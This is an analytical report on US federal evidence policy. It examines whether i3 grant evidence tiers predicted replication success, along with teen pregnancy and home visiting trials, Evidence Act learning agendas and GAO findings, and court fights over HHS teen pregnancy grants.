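The i3 program chose nearly all its grantees without knowing how the first ones had done, because most final evaluations of the 2010 grants did not appear until 2016, the year of its last competition. Lester blamed much of the delay on the requirement to expand and evaluate at the same time, since grantees had to hire staff and recruit schools before the study could begin. He proposed giving more of the lower- and middle-tier grants to programs that already run in several schools, and using some cheaper, shorter studies. These changes would speed up the next round of awards, but they would also favor outcomes that show up quickly, such as spring reading scores, over those that take years, such as graduation.

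## Checking whether the tiers predicted success

Evidence tiers help people choose programs only if those in higher tiers do better when researchers test them again. These repeat tests, called replications, usually involve new people in a new place. i3 offers the best check because it funded programs in three tiers and required an independent evaluation of each. Development applicants could qualify with only a logic model, a diagram of how a program should produce its results, according to slides from the U.S. Department of Education (2016). Upper-tier applicants needed favorable studies. Teen pregnancy and home visiting programs also provide tests, but neither allows as direct a comparison between tiers.

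### The i3 results by tier

Goodson and colleagues collected results for 148 of the 172 grants. The other 24 grantees had not submitted findings by the August 2021 cutoff. Of the 148 evaluations, 112 (76 percent) met What Works Clearinghouse standards, compared with 42 percent of all studies the Clearinghouse has rated. Of those 112, 37 earned the top research rating.

Goodson and colleagues counted a result as positive if the evaluation found at least one statistically significant benefit for students and no significant harm, after correcting for the number of tests. Although 111 of the 148 evaluations had sound student results, only 39 of the 148, or 26 percent, were positive. Chance probably explains few of the positive results. If none of the programs worked and each evaluation tested one outcome, about 3 of the 111 sound evaluations would have been positive. In the most common subject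 areas, evaluators found 48 significant benefits, 19 of which exceeded 0.20 standard deviations, a large gain for a school program.

Success varied greatly by tier. The published counts and percentages imply that 9 Scale-up, 40 Validation and 99 Development grants had completed evaluations.

| Tier | Completed evaluations | Positive results | Share of all evaluations | Share of evaluations with sound student results |
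|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | 9 | 5 | 56% | (combined below) |
| Validation | 40 | 19 | 48% | (combined below) |
| Both upper tiers | 49 | 24 | 49% | about 55% (24 of 44) |
| Development | 99 | 15 | 15% | about 22% (15 of 67) |
| All | 148 | 39 | 26% | 35% (39 of 111) |

The last column corrects for an unfairness to Development grants in the column before it, where an evaluation that failed the Clearinghouse's standards could not count as a success. Nearly all of the 36 that failed were evaluations of Development grants. The last column's numbers are estimates, because the exact number of Development evaluations that met the standards isn't given. More than two-thirds of the 99 did, which is at least 67, so at most 44 of the 111 evaluations that met the standards were from the upper tiers.

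With the failed evaluations removed, upper-tier programs were about 2.4 times as likely to succeed as Development programs, down from 3.2 times. The gap in success rates narrowed only from 34 to 32 percentage points, so failed evaluations explain only a small part of Development's lower success rate.

The gap was wider in the early results. The department published a summary of the first 67 evaluations in 2018. *New Evidence on What Works in Education*, by Abt Global, the research firm that did the study, gives the results by tier. Of the 19 upper-tier grants, 8 had positive results, but only 4 of the 48 Development grants did. Subtracting these from the final totals suggests that about 16 of the next 30 upper-tier grants succeeded, and about 11 of the next 51 Development grants, a rate of 22 percent, up from 8 percent. These estimates are rough because reviewers later replaced some of their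 own ratings with official ones. But the rise fits with another finding, that a growing share of Development evaluations met the standards over time, so some programs that looked weak in 2018 were probably measured poorly.

### What else could explain the gap

Nine Scale-up grants are too few to tell whether that tier did better than Validation. One success more or fewer would have moved the Scale-up tier's success rate by 11 points, and the rate's 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 21 to 86 percent. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Development and the two upper tiers combined.

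The evaluations may not have been equally able to detect an effect. Upper-tier grants were on average more than five times as large as Development grants, so their evaluations probably included many more students. Suppose that two-thirds of the programs in every tier worked, and that evaluations detected 30 percent of the working programs in the Development tier and 80 percent in the upper tiers. About 21 percent of Development grants and 54 percent of upper-tier grants would then have had positive results. Those rates almost exactly match the last column of the table, even though the tiers in this example would not have predicted which programs worked.

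Probably fewer than two-thirds of new ideas in education work. *Innovation Grants Yield Some Clear Winners, Lessons to Learn* (Sparks, 2018) cited an estimate by the Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy that about 12 percent of rigorously evaluated education programs show positive results. Schneider (2018), then director of the Institute of Education Sciences, wrote in *A More Systematic Approach to Replicating Research* that the institute's two research centers had completed roughly 300 tests of interventions. Most found no impact, and about a third showed some evidence of success.

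A milder version of the same problem is quite possible. If Development evaluations detected half of the programs that worked, the results would imply that about 42 percent of Development programs and 67 percent of upper-tier programs worked. That difference is still real, but much smaller than 15 percent against 49. Researchers could test for this problem by comparing only evaluations of similar size, using the data files available through the Institute of Education Sciences' *Evaluation of Investing in Innovation* page.

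Nearly half of the grantees aimed to improve more than one academic subject, which gave them more chances to show a benefit but also more chances to show a harm that would disqualify them.

Another difficulty is that programs with strong evidence tend to be run by strong organizations. Patrick Lester told Sparks that successful grantees "are often well-funded, have top-notch people". An organization that has already been through a good trial is probably better at training staff and at noticing when a school drifts from the plan. Among Development grantees, 36 percent did not carry out their program as intended, and many of them were running it at several sites for the first time. So the tiers may have predicted success partly by picking out capable organizations. This matters to a school district, which has to run the program it buys with its own staff.

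Even the Scale-up results may not describe the programs at full scale. Most of these grantees reached their target number of students, but about two-thirds left a fairly large number of participating schools, teachers or students out of the evaluation, often without clearly explaining why. KIPP used its $50 million grant to help double its enrollment from 27,000 to more than 55,000, according to Education Week's *i3 Grants*. Its evaluators used admission lotteries and found that two years at a KIPP middle school raised math scores by the equivalent of moving from the 40th to the 50th percentile in the state. That is a big gain, but schools hold lotteries only when they have more applicants than places, so the result may not apply to less popular KIPP schools.

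Programs also change between tests. Building Assets, Reducing Risks began as a year of teacher training in using data to help students through school transitions, and won a Development grant. By 2018 it had become a three-year program in more than 56 districts and had won a top-tier grant from i3's successor. Its director told Sparks that a first idea rarely produces a consistent benefit. The changes probably improved the program, but the larger grant paid for something rather different from what the first evaluators tested.

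### The teen pregnancy replications

In the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program, upper-tier grantees chose a program from an approved list, and many had no part in developing it. They were therefore in much the same position as a school district choosing a program.

The evidence behind the list was thin. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) reviewed the research and found 88 studies of adequate quality, 87 percent of them randomized trials. It identified 31 program models with at least one significant benefit for pregnancy, sexually transmitted infections or sexual activity, and no harmful effect. The smallest study had 62 participants, so any significant benefit it found was probably exaggerated. HHS (2019) acknowledged that the evidence for most models came from a single study, often conducted by the program's developer many years earlier.

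The department then paid for new tests and released 41 evaluations in 2016, 90 percent of them randomized trials, according to a Child Welfare League of America notice, *New Evidence on Effectiveness of Teen Pregnancy Prevention*. The Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank, concluded that replications of the "evidence-based" models had overwhelmingly been ineffective. Abt Global's *Do Effective Teen Pregnancy Prevention Programs Continue to Work?* reported more mixed results for replications of four models, some of which changed sexual risk behavior while others did not.

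Researchers tested three program models at nine sites to find out whether a program's results carry over from place to place. They followed up with participants after 6 to 12 months and again after 18 to 24 months. The models were Reducing the Risk, a classroom curriculum; ¡Cuídate!, which aimed to reduce the risk of HIV and other infections; and the Safer Sex Intervention, which served high-risk teenage girls in clinics. Abt Global's *Teen Pregnancy Prevention Study Finds Benefits* reported that the Safer Sex Intervention reduced unprotected sex.

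*Innovation to Impact*, the introduction to a journal issue on the program, reports that 8 of 19 evaluations (42 percent) of new and innovative approaches, the lower tier, found benefits. If the Heritage Foundation is right about the replications, new approaches did better than listed ones, which is the reverse of the i3 pattern. Besides untested ideas, though, the lower tier included programs with preliminary evidence and major adaptations of programs that had already worked.

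There are several likely reasons a listed program might fail on a second try. The first result may have been lucky or exaggerated, or the program may be out of date. Amy Feldman Farb and Amy Margolis, two officials who worked on the grants, warned in a passage quoted by the Heritage Foundation that programs that worked decades ago may not work today, or with different young people. Heritage added that an unusually gifted instructor, whom a replication cannot copy, may matter more than a faithfully taught curriculum.

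These are good reasons to distrust a list built on single old studies, but the replications alone don't justify ending the program's funding, which the Heritage Foundation recommended. The same program paid for the trials that exposed the weak models and for the eight new approaches that showed benefits, and ending it would have stopped both kinds of work. A narrower remedy would be to require a second, independent trial before a model can compete for the larger share of the money.

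### The national home visiting trial

The 2010 home visiting law required an evaluation of the program's early years, which became the Mother and Infant Home Visiting Program Evaluation (MIHOPE). It was a randomized trial of home visiting as local agencies ordinarily ran it. Between October 2012 and October 2015, 4,229 families entered the study at 88 local programs in 12 states. Researchers assigned each family to a local home visiting program or to a control group that received information about other services nearby.

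The trial covered the four evidence-based models that at least 10 states had chosen in their first plans. *Impacts on Family Outcomes of Evidence-Based Early Childhood Home Visiting* (Michalopoulos, Faucetta and colleagues, 2019) describes substantial differences among them. Nurse-Family Partnership sends nurses with bachelor's degrees to first-time mothers. Healthy Families America concentrates on families at risk of child maltreatment and requires visitors to have at least a high school credential. Early Head Start's home-based option and Parents as Teachers focus more on parenting and school readiness.

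Portilla, Faucetta and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Early Years*, summarized the results up to kindergarten:

| Age of child | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| About 15 months | A wide range of family outcomes | Benefits, mostly similar to those in earlier studies of the models but somewhat smaller |
| About 2.5 and 3.5 years | Six main outcomes at each age, from short parent surveys | Only one estimated effect was significant |
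| Kindergarten or first grade | 66 outcomes, grouped under eight questions | Significant benefits on six of the eight questions |

The weak results in the middle row come from 30-minute surveys that could not fully cover any of the law's outcome areas. But when the researchers analyzed all the survey outcomes together, they found benefits in parents' support for learning and in children's functioning.

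For the kindergarten follow-up, the researchers grouped the 66 outcomes in advance instead of testing them one at a time and reporting the best. For each group, they calculated how often a pattern of effects at least as favorable as the observed one would occur if home visiting did nothing. Six of the eight tests were significant, which is strong evidence that the programs helped, because chance alone would produce fewer than one significant result on average. The method doesn't measure how much the programs helped, and a group's result can be significant because of many small improvements.

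Five of the six favorable results concerned mothers and families: coping and parenting behavior, mental and behavioral health, interaction between parent and child, conflict and maltreatment, and family finances. The sixth was children's social and emotional functioning at home. The pattern at school was similar but not significant, perhaps because fewer teachers responded. The researchers found no significant effect on children's cognitive, language and math skills. School readiness is one of the goals in the law, so a state that paid for home visiting mainly to raise early test scores would have reason to be disappointed, unlike a state that wanted to improve mothers' mental health.

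MIHOPE's results are encouraging for the top tier. Programs that had earned the evidence-based label through earlier studies still produced benefits, though somewhat smaller, across 88 ordinary agencies. But every program in the trial used an evidence-based model, so the trial can't show whether the newer, "promising" models that states may also fund would have done worse.

### A filter or a coin toss

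Lester's 2017 review of the first 44 final i3 evaluations found positive effects in 50 percent of the upper-tier grants and 20 percent of the Development grants. Lester thought these rates were probably better than in other education research, and took the optimistic view that the tiers work as a filter. A more pessimistic reading is that a program with good evidence, a large grant and an experienced organization behind it still has only about an even chance of succeeding again. Barbara Goodson, who led the i3 study, told Sparks that on seeing the overall rate "you don't know if you should be really excited or really disappointed".

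An even chance of passing again is about what one would expect. In the earlier example of 100 programs, 57 percent of those that passed one modest trial really worked. If a second, larger trial detects 80 percent of the programs that work, about 47 percent will pass again, close to the Validation rate of 48 percent. The match is partly a coincidence, since the example rests on a guess about how many programs work. But a retest rate near one-half can occur without bad studies or careless grantees. Somewhat more than half of the retested programs probably work, because even a good second trial misses some that do.

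If the tiers are a filter, an agency should spend most of its money on the upper tiers, as i3 did. Nearly half of the upper-tier grants with completed evaluations produced another positive result, compared with about one in seven Development grants. But the lower tier is a cheaper place to look for new programs. At the average award sizes, i3 spent about $22 million on Development grants for each positive result and about $37 million on upper-tier grants. The upper-tier grants also served many more students, so the two figures are not directly comparable. An agency that dropped its lowest tier to improve its success rate would soon run out of programs to expand.

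If programs in the top tier succeed only about half the time, the agency should keep testing them after they reach it and avoid committing all the money at once. Suppose it makes 100 upper-tier grants of $18 million each and 49 of the programs succeed. Paying everything up front costs $1.8 billion. Paying $6 million first, and the remaining $12 million only after a favorable result, costs about $1.19 billion, or about a third less. The delay would be long, since most of the first i3 evaluations took six years. Some effective programs would also lose their second payment because the trial missed the effect, especially if the smaller first payment funded a smaller trial.

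The evidence supports both paying more for programs with better evidence and continuing to evaluate them, but federal law often does only the first. ESSA requires examining a program's effects only for the lowest tier, so a district can buy a program with a "strong" rating and never check whether its own students gain anything. That rating is also easier to earn than eligibility for an i3 Validation or Scale-up grant was, and the district has to run the program itself, so the district's chance of success is probably lower than i3's 49 percent.

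Family First has a similar gap, because the department can waive evaluations of "well-supported" services. The waiver saves states money and paperwork, but it removes the studies that would show whether top-tier services work as well as expected. A cheaper compromise would be to waive separate state evaluations and pay for one trial across many agencies, as Congress did with home visiting.

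## Planning new evidence under the 2018 Evidence Act

Congress ordered the national home visiting trial in the same law that funded the visits. Most federal programs have no such order, so the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018 (the Evidence Act) makes agencies responsible for deciding which of their programs to study next. It requires 24 agencies, generally the largest, to list the questions they need answered, plan studies, and review whether they have the staff and data to do the work.

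The *Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (U.S. Congress, 2020) has no evidence tiers, although people often assume from its name that it ranks evidence. It sets no minimum number of studies, states no preference for randomized trials, and places no condition on what a state or school district may buy with federal money.

### What counts as evidence

The act defines evidence as "information produced as a result of statistical activities conducted for a statistical purpose". Under the U.S. Code's *Public Printing and Documents*, those activities include collecting or analyzing data to describe groups or make estimates about them, and the purpose cannot involve identifying individuals. A randomized trial of a tutoring program fits this definition, and so does a count of the pupils who receive tutoring. The definition sets no quality standard, so a poor survey also fits.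 A legal analysis or an expert's argument probably does not, because neither produces an estimate about a group.

The bill that Speaker Paul Ryan introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2017* (2017), had a wider definition of evidence that included evaluation and "policy research and analysis". The final act's planning provisions borrow their definition from the rules on confidential statistics. A narrow definition makes sense in those rules because they limit what officials can do with personal records, but it fits less well in a law about planning research, much of which is not statistical.

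The narrowing has had little practical effect. The act defines evaluation separately, as a systematic assessment of how effective and efficient a program, policy or organization is, and it requires agencies to plan evaluations whatever "evidence" means. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, also reads the word broadly. In OMB's *Phase 1 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2019), a memorandum known as M-19-23, it divided evidence into four kinds. For a tutoring program, they might look like this:

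- Foundational fact finding: how many third graders read below grade level
- Policy analysis: what it would cost to guarantee all of them a tutor
- Performance measurement: how many sessions pupils attend each month
- Program evaluation: whether tutored pupils read better than they would have otherwise

OMB describes the four kinds of evidence as interdependent and does not rank them. This broad reading comes from guidance, which OMB can change without Congress.

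OMB's *Phase 4 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2020), memorandum M-20-12, set five standards for federal evaluations: relevance and utility, rigor, independence and objectivity, transparency, and ethics. The rigor standard requires the "most appropriate design and methods" for a study's question, balanced against its timeline, feasibility and resources. For example, an agency can find out how many eligible families never apply for a benefit with a good survey, but not with a randomized trial. That survey would not qualify under ESSA's tiers, which concern only whether a program works.

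The memorandum also lists ten leading practices, which agencies can adapt to their circumstances. They include publishing a study's design in advance and giving evaluation staff the authority to release findings, neither of which ESSA's definition requires. These two practices make it harder for an agency to withhold unfavorable findings.

The flexible standard is weaker when the question is whether a program works. An agency could choose a before-and-after comparison, cite cost or time, and still call the design appropriate. OMB said it wanted to avoid "one-size-fits-all" rules, which is reasonable for agencies as different as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Small Business Administration. But this leaves a lot to the judgment of each agency's evaluators.

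### From a commission to a law

The act grew out of a commission that Ryan, a Republican, and Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat, created through a 2016 law. The president and congressional leaders appointed its 15 members, five of them for their expertise in privacy, according to COSSA's *Commission on Evidence-Based Policymaking Releases Final Report*, a notice from an association of social science organizations. Katharine Abraham of the University of Maryland chaired the commission, and Ron Haskins of the Brookings Institution was co-chair.

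The commission's report, released in September 2017, was largely about data. In a passage reproduced in The GovLab's *The Promise of Evidence-Based Policymaking*, the commissioners wrote that many barriers kept government data from being useful as evidence, and that existing laws did not protect privacy in the best way. They proposed a National Secure Data Service to give researchers data access while protecting privacy. Abraham (2017) listed three themes in her slides on the report: better access to data, stronger privacy protection, and greater capacity inside and outside government.

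This diagnosis helps explain why the act has no tiers. Tiers are useful when good studies exist and people who spend public money ignore them. The commission was mainly concerned with getting the studies done in the first place.

Ryan introduced his bill less than eight weeks after the report came out, and the president signed the final version in January 2019. OMB says the report prompted the law, and Results for America's *Evidence Act Brief* (2019) says the law was based largely on the commission's recommendations. However, Congress set up an advisory committee on data sharing instead of the data service, and the committee had to close within two years of its first meeting.

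Congress also loosened the planning rules in Ryan's bill. The bill would have required each agency to send Congress and OMB a new plan every year, covering at least four years, and OMB to merge the plans and point out duplication. Under the final act, each agency includes its plan in its strategic plan, which it rewrites every four years, and no one is required to merge the plans. Congress also dropped the bill's ban on an agency's chief evaluation officer holding certain other posts, such as chief financial officer, and added a section titled "Use of existing resources".

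The enacted law also left out a council of evaluation officers that the bill would have established. OMB set up a similar council through its 2019 memorandum, but a later budget director could end it just as easily.

### What an agency has to do

| Duty | What the agency produces | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Name officials | An evaluation officer, a statistical official and a chief data officer | By July 13, 2019 |
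| Write a learning agenda | A multi-year list of questions, with the data and methods needed to answer them and the likely obstacles | Every four years at first, with a yearly review |
| Write an evaluation plan | The key questions of each "significant" evaluation that will begin in the coming fiscal year, and any major new data collections | Every year |
| Assess capacity | A review of the agency's statistics, evaluation, research and analysis | Every four years, starting in 2022 |
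| Open its data | A plan for making data public | Updated every year |

The evaluation officer leads most of this work. The act requires agencies to choose the officer for expertise in evaluation and without regard to political affiliation. OMB went further in its memorandum *Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2021), saying that the officer should be a senior career employee with as few other roles as practicable. This restored some of the protection in Ryan's bill. Independence matters because program managers have an interest in which questions an evaluation covers.

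The statistical official advises on statistical methods and is the head of the agency's statistical bureau if it has one. The chief data officer manages the agency's data, and evaluators often depend on that officer for the records they need.

OMB and most agencies call the act's evidence-building plan a learning agenda. The agency has to consult the public, state and local governments, and outside researchers while preparing it. OMB's 2019 memorandum advises agencies to write questions specific enough to answer, and gives the example of whether online or paper eligibility forms get people enrolled in a program faster. A larger question, such as whether a grant program helps the people it serves, may take years to answer, so OMB suggests starting with smaller ones, such as how grantees run the program in different places.

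Agencies posted their first full set of learning agendas on March 28, 2022, according to OMB's *Evidence Act Milestone!* (2022), more than three years after the act became law. In its fiscal year 2023 budget documents, OMB argued that these plans would reduce scattered, ad hoc studies and direct money to the questions that matter most for decisions.

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *If We’ve Learned Anything It is that Learning Agendas Bring Evidence*, agencies have had no dedicated funding for their learning agendas. The Data Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes better use of government data, analyzed the agendas and suggested that the lack of funding may be keeping some agencies from carrying them out. States can spend part of their reemployment services grants on evaluation, but an agency usually has to take money from something else to answer the questions on its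 agenda.

Each agency decides which evaluations are "significant" enough to include in its evaluation plan. OMB suggests considering how important the program is, how many people or dollars it involves, and whether the study would fill an important gap in knowledge. This discretion keeps the plans to a manageable length, but also lets an agency leave out a study that might embarrass it.

Starting with the fiscal year 2027 planning cycle, OMB's *Section 290—Evaluation and Evidence-Building Activities* (2025) instructs agencies to combine the learning agenda and the evaluation plan into one evidence plan, update it every year, and limit it to three to five priority questions. The yearly schedule resembles the one in Ryan's original bill. A short list should be easier to finish and harder to ignore. But the limit is the same for a small agency as for the Department of Health and Human Services,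 which has far more programs to study. Agencies may also pass over questions that take many years in favor of those they can answer before the next update.

The act makes government data open by default, with exceptions for privacy, security and other reasons. Implementation has been slow. OMB promised detailed guidance in 2019 but had not issued it by June 2021. Varnell (2025), in *Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018*, a primer for the Data Foundation, wrote that agencies had only recently begun to release their open data plans.

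Other provisions of the act help researchers use confidential federal records for statistical work. The act leaves state confidentiality laws in place, so a state with such a law can still refuse to share its records. Some states' refusal to share wage records held up evaluations of the Workforce Innovation Fund, and the act would not have solved that problem.

### Following a question to a decision

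Planning new evidence is worthwhile only if the answers change what agencies do. The best-documented case in GAO's *Evidence-Based Policymaking* (2024), a review of the first capacity assessments, comes from the Education Department, which asked whether career and technical education helps students succeed in school and at work.

In 2018 the department's career education office began paying for a research network run by the Institute of Education Sciences. The network's six studies found that participants in career education programs were more likely to graduate from high school, enroll in college and earn degrees. The department then included further research on the topic in its learning agenda for fiscal years 2022 to 2026. At the end of fiscal year 2023, the two offices offered new research grants to learn more about which practices work.

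The process ended with a decision to pay for more research, and GAO describes no change in how the department distributes career education money or in what schools teach. Schools are under little pressure to respond to the findings, because the 2018 career education law accepts even ESSA's lowest tier as evidence-based. Whether the new grants produce useful answers depends partly on an institute that lost staff and contracts in early 2025.

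The Evidence Act also can't easily be credited with much of this, because the research network began before the act became law and the learning agenda continued existing work. Continuing that work may still be useful, since an agency could easily have dropped the topic after the first studies. GAO did not verify what agencies wrote about themselves in their assessments, so this account is essentially the department's own.

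The Transportation Department got less far with one of its questions. In March 2022 it reported that it lacked the data to study how fairly transportation serves different groups of people. In February 2023 it planned to model the effects on different groups with existing data, study the feasibility of collecting new data, and then collect the data if money was available. By April 2024 it was still working on the feasibility study, with no answer to the question and no assurance of money for new data. A new administration could also easily abandon the question, because it was so closely tied to the Biden administration's priorities.

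The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has been more persistent in studying whether its grant recipients meet their commitments. It published reports on the first year of work, the second year, and the third and fourth years together, the last in October 2024. In 2026 it invited public comments on a draft evidence plan for fiscal year 2027. Outsiders can't easily find out whether the answers changed how the EPA awards or monitors grants, because the act's planning provisions require agencies to publish their questions but not how they used the answers.

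### What agencies said about their own capacity

The capacity assessment is meant to show whether an agency is able to answer its questions. Agencies have made some progress in building that capacity. OMB (2024) reported that nearly all of the 24 agencies had adopted evaluation policies. But in a 2020 GAO survey, only a third to a half of federal managers said their agencies had each of several things they needed, such as staff with the right skills.

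For its 2024 review, GAO read the 23 assessments that agencies had published and interviewed officials at all 24 agencies. The Defense Department had not published one. Its officials attributed this to a reorganization and said they planned to publish by February 2026, when the second round of assessments was due. The act has no penalty for missing the deadline.

Officials from 21 agencies described the benefits and difficulties of the first round. Those at 18 agencies had struggled to find out where research was going on because it was spread among many offices. Looking for it helped them understand what their agency could already do and put them in touch with colleagues doing similar work. At 12 agencies, staff understood basic terms differently, and some confused evaluations with audits. Officials expected the next round to be easier.

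Officials at 16 agencies said time or resources were tight. To meet the new requirements, officials at some agencies moved staff and money from other work. They spent some of the money meant for program evaluations on assessing their agencies' capacity to do evaluations.

Other problems remained unresolved at 18 of the 23 agencies:

| Problem | Agencies reporting it |
|---|---|
| Interpreting the guidance | 13 |
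| Choosing a method for the assessment | 13 |
| Understanding what the assessment was for and who would use it | 8 |

The act requires agencies to judge whether their research strikes an "appropriate balance" between needs such as learning, management and accountability. OMB did not explain how to judge this. Six agencies described their needs without discussing balance, and three discussed balance without mentioning the different needs. Congress could not have compared agencies on this point.

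Agencies also worried about how others would use the results of their self-assessments, including in decisions about their budgets. Three agencies mostly listed opportunities for improvement without fully identifying the weaknesses behind them. Two of the three had a more detailed internal version, and staff or leaders had sometimes objected to publishing the weaknesses because of how they might look. Nine agencies rated themselves on a scale from low to high capacity, and GAO found that these ratings gave a clear picture of their strengths and gaps.

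GAO recommended that OMB use the council of evaluation officers to find out what guidance the agencies needed and to collect lessons about methods. OMB neither agreed nor disagreed. Those lessons could easily be lost, since officials at 12 agencies said that people who had worked on the first assessments had since left, including the evaluation officer in several cases.

### The missing link to management

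The Federal Agency Performance Act of 2024 requires agencies to review progress toward their strategic goals every year, use evidence in the review, and identify what else they need to learn. Because the learning agenda is supposed to support the same goals, the yearly review should help agency leaders use the agenda's results in their decisions.

OMB has done little to make this happen. GAO found in *Government Performance Management* (2026) that OMB's August 2025 guidance fully covered only 10 of the law's 15 requirements for the reviews. Among other things, it left out the roles of the evaluation officer, the statistical official and the chief data officer, the three officials whom the Evidence Act put in charge of evidence. GAO asked OMB about the gaps in December 2025 and again in March 2026, but had received no answer by June.

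Three of the four agencies GAO examined held no strategic review in 2025. State Department officials said they were busy with a reorganization. Treasury officials said they had worked on new goals for their next strategic plan. General Services Administration officials said OMB had told them not to hold a review, but they gave GAO no document confirming this. Only the Department of Homeland Security held one, and it had started preparing before the law passed. Findings from four agencies can't be generalized to all 24, and 2025 was the first year of a new administration, when old goals were about to change. Treasury and the General Services Administration planned to hold reviews in 2026.

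GAO also found that OMB had wrongly told agencies that their transition-year reports could omit results on goals the new administration no longer shared. The law has no such exception. Four-year research projects will often finish under a different president than they began under, so the exception would keep some findings out of the reports just as they became available.

### Judging answers and asking questions

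The Evidence Act requires the agencies that award federal money to decide what to study next, which they set out in a learning agenda. Evidence tiers apply to people who want to spend that money, and are used to judge studies that already exist. A learning agenda is therefore useful in a field with no good studies, where a strict tier requirement would only disqualify every program.

The two tools can also conflict, because no general rule connects them. Suppose the Education Department made tutoring a priority question, ran a large trial of a popular program and found no benefit. Under ESSA's one-study rule, districts could still buy the program with school improvement money if an older study was favorable, so the new trial might have no effect.

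A better connection would start with ESSA's lowest tier, which requires an examination of effects that most districts are too small to do well. Suppose 60 districts each want to use ordinary Title I money to start the same new tutoring program in one school. Sixty separate examinations of one school each would show very little. If the department made the program a priority question, it could invite all 60 districts into one study, choose 30 schools by lottery to start this year, and have the other 30 start a year later. Sixty schools should be enough to detect a modest effect, and every school would still get the program.

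The study would measure only the first year's gains, and districts that volunteered might differ from those that did not. It would also use at least a fifth of the department's allowance of priority questions under OMB's current rules. Even so, it would give the 60 districts an answer, and the next district to consider the program would have a study it could assign to an evidence tier.

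## Enforcing evidence requirements when an administration changes course

A good study often takes longer than a presidential term, so an evidence rule has to remain in force under officials who would prefer not to follow it. Enforcement depends largely on whom the rule binds. ESSA's tiers bind school districts, and state and federal officials are supposed to enforce them. The evidence rule in the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program binds the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) itself, so grantees have had to sue to enforce it. President Trump's administrations have tried to end or remake the program in both of his terms.

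A few lines in the annual spending law reserve three-quarters of the grant money for "replicating programs that have been proven effective through rigorous evaluation" and the rest for new approaches.

### The grants that ended early

HHS made 81 five-year grants in 2015, according to *Policy and Research, LLC v. Department of Health and Human Services*, a page by Public Citizen, which represented four of the grantees. In July 2017 the department told grantees in their annual award notices that their projects would end in June 2018, two years early. The notices included no reason.

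The four grantees sued under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary and capricious". HHS did not dispute that its one-sentence notice fell short of the act's requirements, but argued that courts could not review the decision because the agency had not terminated any grant and had only declined to fund the last two years.

In *Policy and Research, LLC v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2018), Judge Ketanji Brown Jackson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia held that cutting a five-year project short was a termination under the department's own grant regulations. Because the department had broken those regulations and given no explanation for its decision, she canceled the decision and ordered the department to process the grantees' applications for further funding as if it had never ended the grants. *Healthy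 Futures of Texas v. Department of Health and Human Services* applied the same reasoning to a class of other grantees.

Jackson's reasoning would have protected a five-year grant for almost any purpose, because it did not depend on the evidence rule. The grantees had also claimed that HHS was withholding money in violation of the spending law, but they dropped that claim when HHS said it would offer the money to other teen pregnancy projects.

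### The rewritten competition

HHS then changed the terms of the funding. Its 2018 announcements required every grantee to use all the elements of one of two checklists. One helps organizations choose programs that support "sexual risk avoidance", meaning abstinence. The other lists questions for judging whether a curriculum shares the features of effective curricula. Using a checklist was worth 25 of 100 points in the competition for proven programs and 30 in the competition for new ones.

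Three federal trial courts ruled on the announcements within a day of each other. In Oregon, Judge You blocked the competition for proven programs in *Multnomah County v. Alex M. Azar II* because it violated the spending law. In New York, Judge Buchwald's *Memorandum and Order* blocked it on the same ground and also found it arbitrary, but upheld the competition for new programs. The court in Washington State dismissed its case, holding that the Planned Parenthood affiliates that had sued lacked standing, the legal right to bring the claim.

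Only the Washington case went through a full appeal. In *Planned Parenthood of Greater v. USHHS* (2020), the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reversed the dismissal. Judge Ronald Gould wrote for the majority that an applicant is injured when an agency unlawfully tilts a competition, even if it decides not to enter.

The majority then relied on a dictionary definition to interpret the spending law. It read "replicate" as copying exactly, which is impossible if the original has never existed. The checklists were tools rather than programs, and no one had ever run a program containing every element of either one. HHS replied that the elements came from proven programs, but the court held that the law pays for the replication of effective programs, "not of elements of programs". The competition for proven programs was therefore unlawful. The competition for new programs did not violate the law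 on its face, because Congress meant that money for experiments. The court sent back the question of whether HHS had acted arbitrarily in that competition. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen agreed that the affiliates could sue, but would have let the trial court consider the merits first.

These rulings require only that a program exist and have passed a test. They don't settle how many studies it needs or whether later failures count. A curriculum with one favorable trial and several unsuccessful replications might still qualify, as might an abstinence program with a good trial.

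The victory also came too late for the 2018 money, which HHS had already given to an existing grantee. HHS dropped the checklists from its 2019 competition for proven programs but said it still intended "a substantially similar approach" in the future.

### The second attempt

In July 2025 HHS sent grantees a policy notice telling them to align their projects with the president's executive orders. The notice barred teaching "gender ideology" and content that "encourages, normalizes, or promotes sexual activity for minors", and it required grantees to tell parents in advance and give them a way to opt out. HHS said that the previous administration had been wrong to approve some materials and that it was only enforcing existing law.

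Three Planned Parenthood grantees challenged the notice in *Planned Parenthood of Greater New York v. HHS* (2025). Judge Beryl Howell struck it down, finding it too vague to follow. The department's file contained no study or analysis of how the changes would affect the programs. Government lawyers told her that the notice neither banned discussing sex nor required abstinence-only teaching. She called this clarification helpful but could not find it in the notice.

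The administration had proposed no money for the program in fiscal year 2026, but Congress provided $101 million, divided as usual, and a separate $35 million for abstinence education. In June 2026 HHS announced new competitions that required every grantee to include abstinence education and "body literacy", which it defined as understanding how the body works in a state of health. Three days later it began canceling existing grants. South Seattle Emerald's *Federal Judge Halts Proposed HHS Changes to Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program* (2026) reported 53 canceled grants out of 67, worth nearly $70 million.

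HHS told the grantees that some curricula normalized adolescent sexual activity and were inappropriate for the age group. It also wanted teenagers to hear more about the health risks of contraception. Critics answered that abstinence-only teaching does not work. *Court Blocks Trump Admin.'s Abstinence Emphasis in Teen Pregnancy Program* (Langreo, 2026) reports that, according to sex education experts, nobody had shown that it changes young people's behavior.

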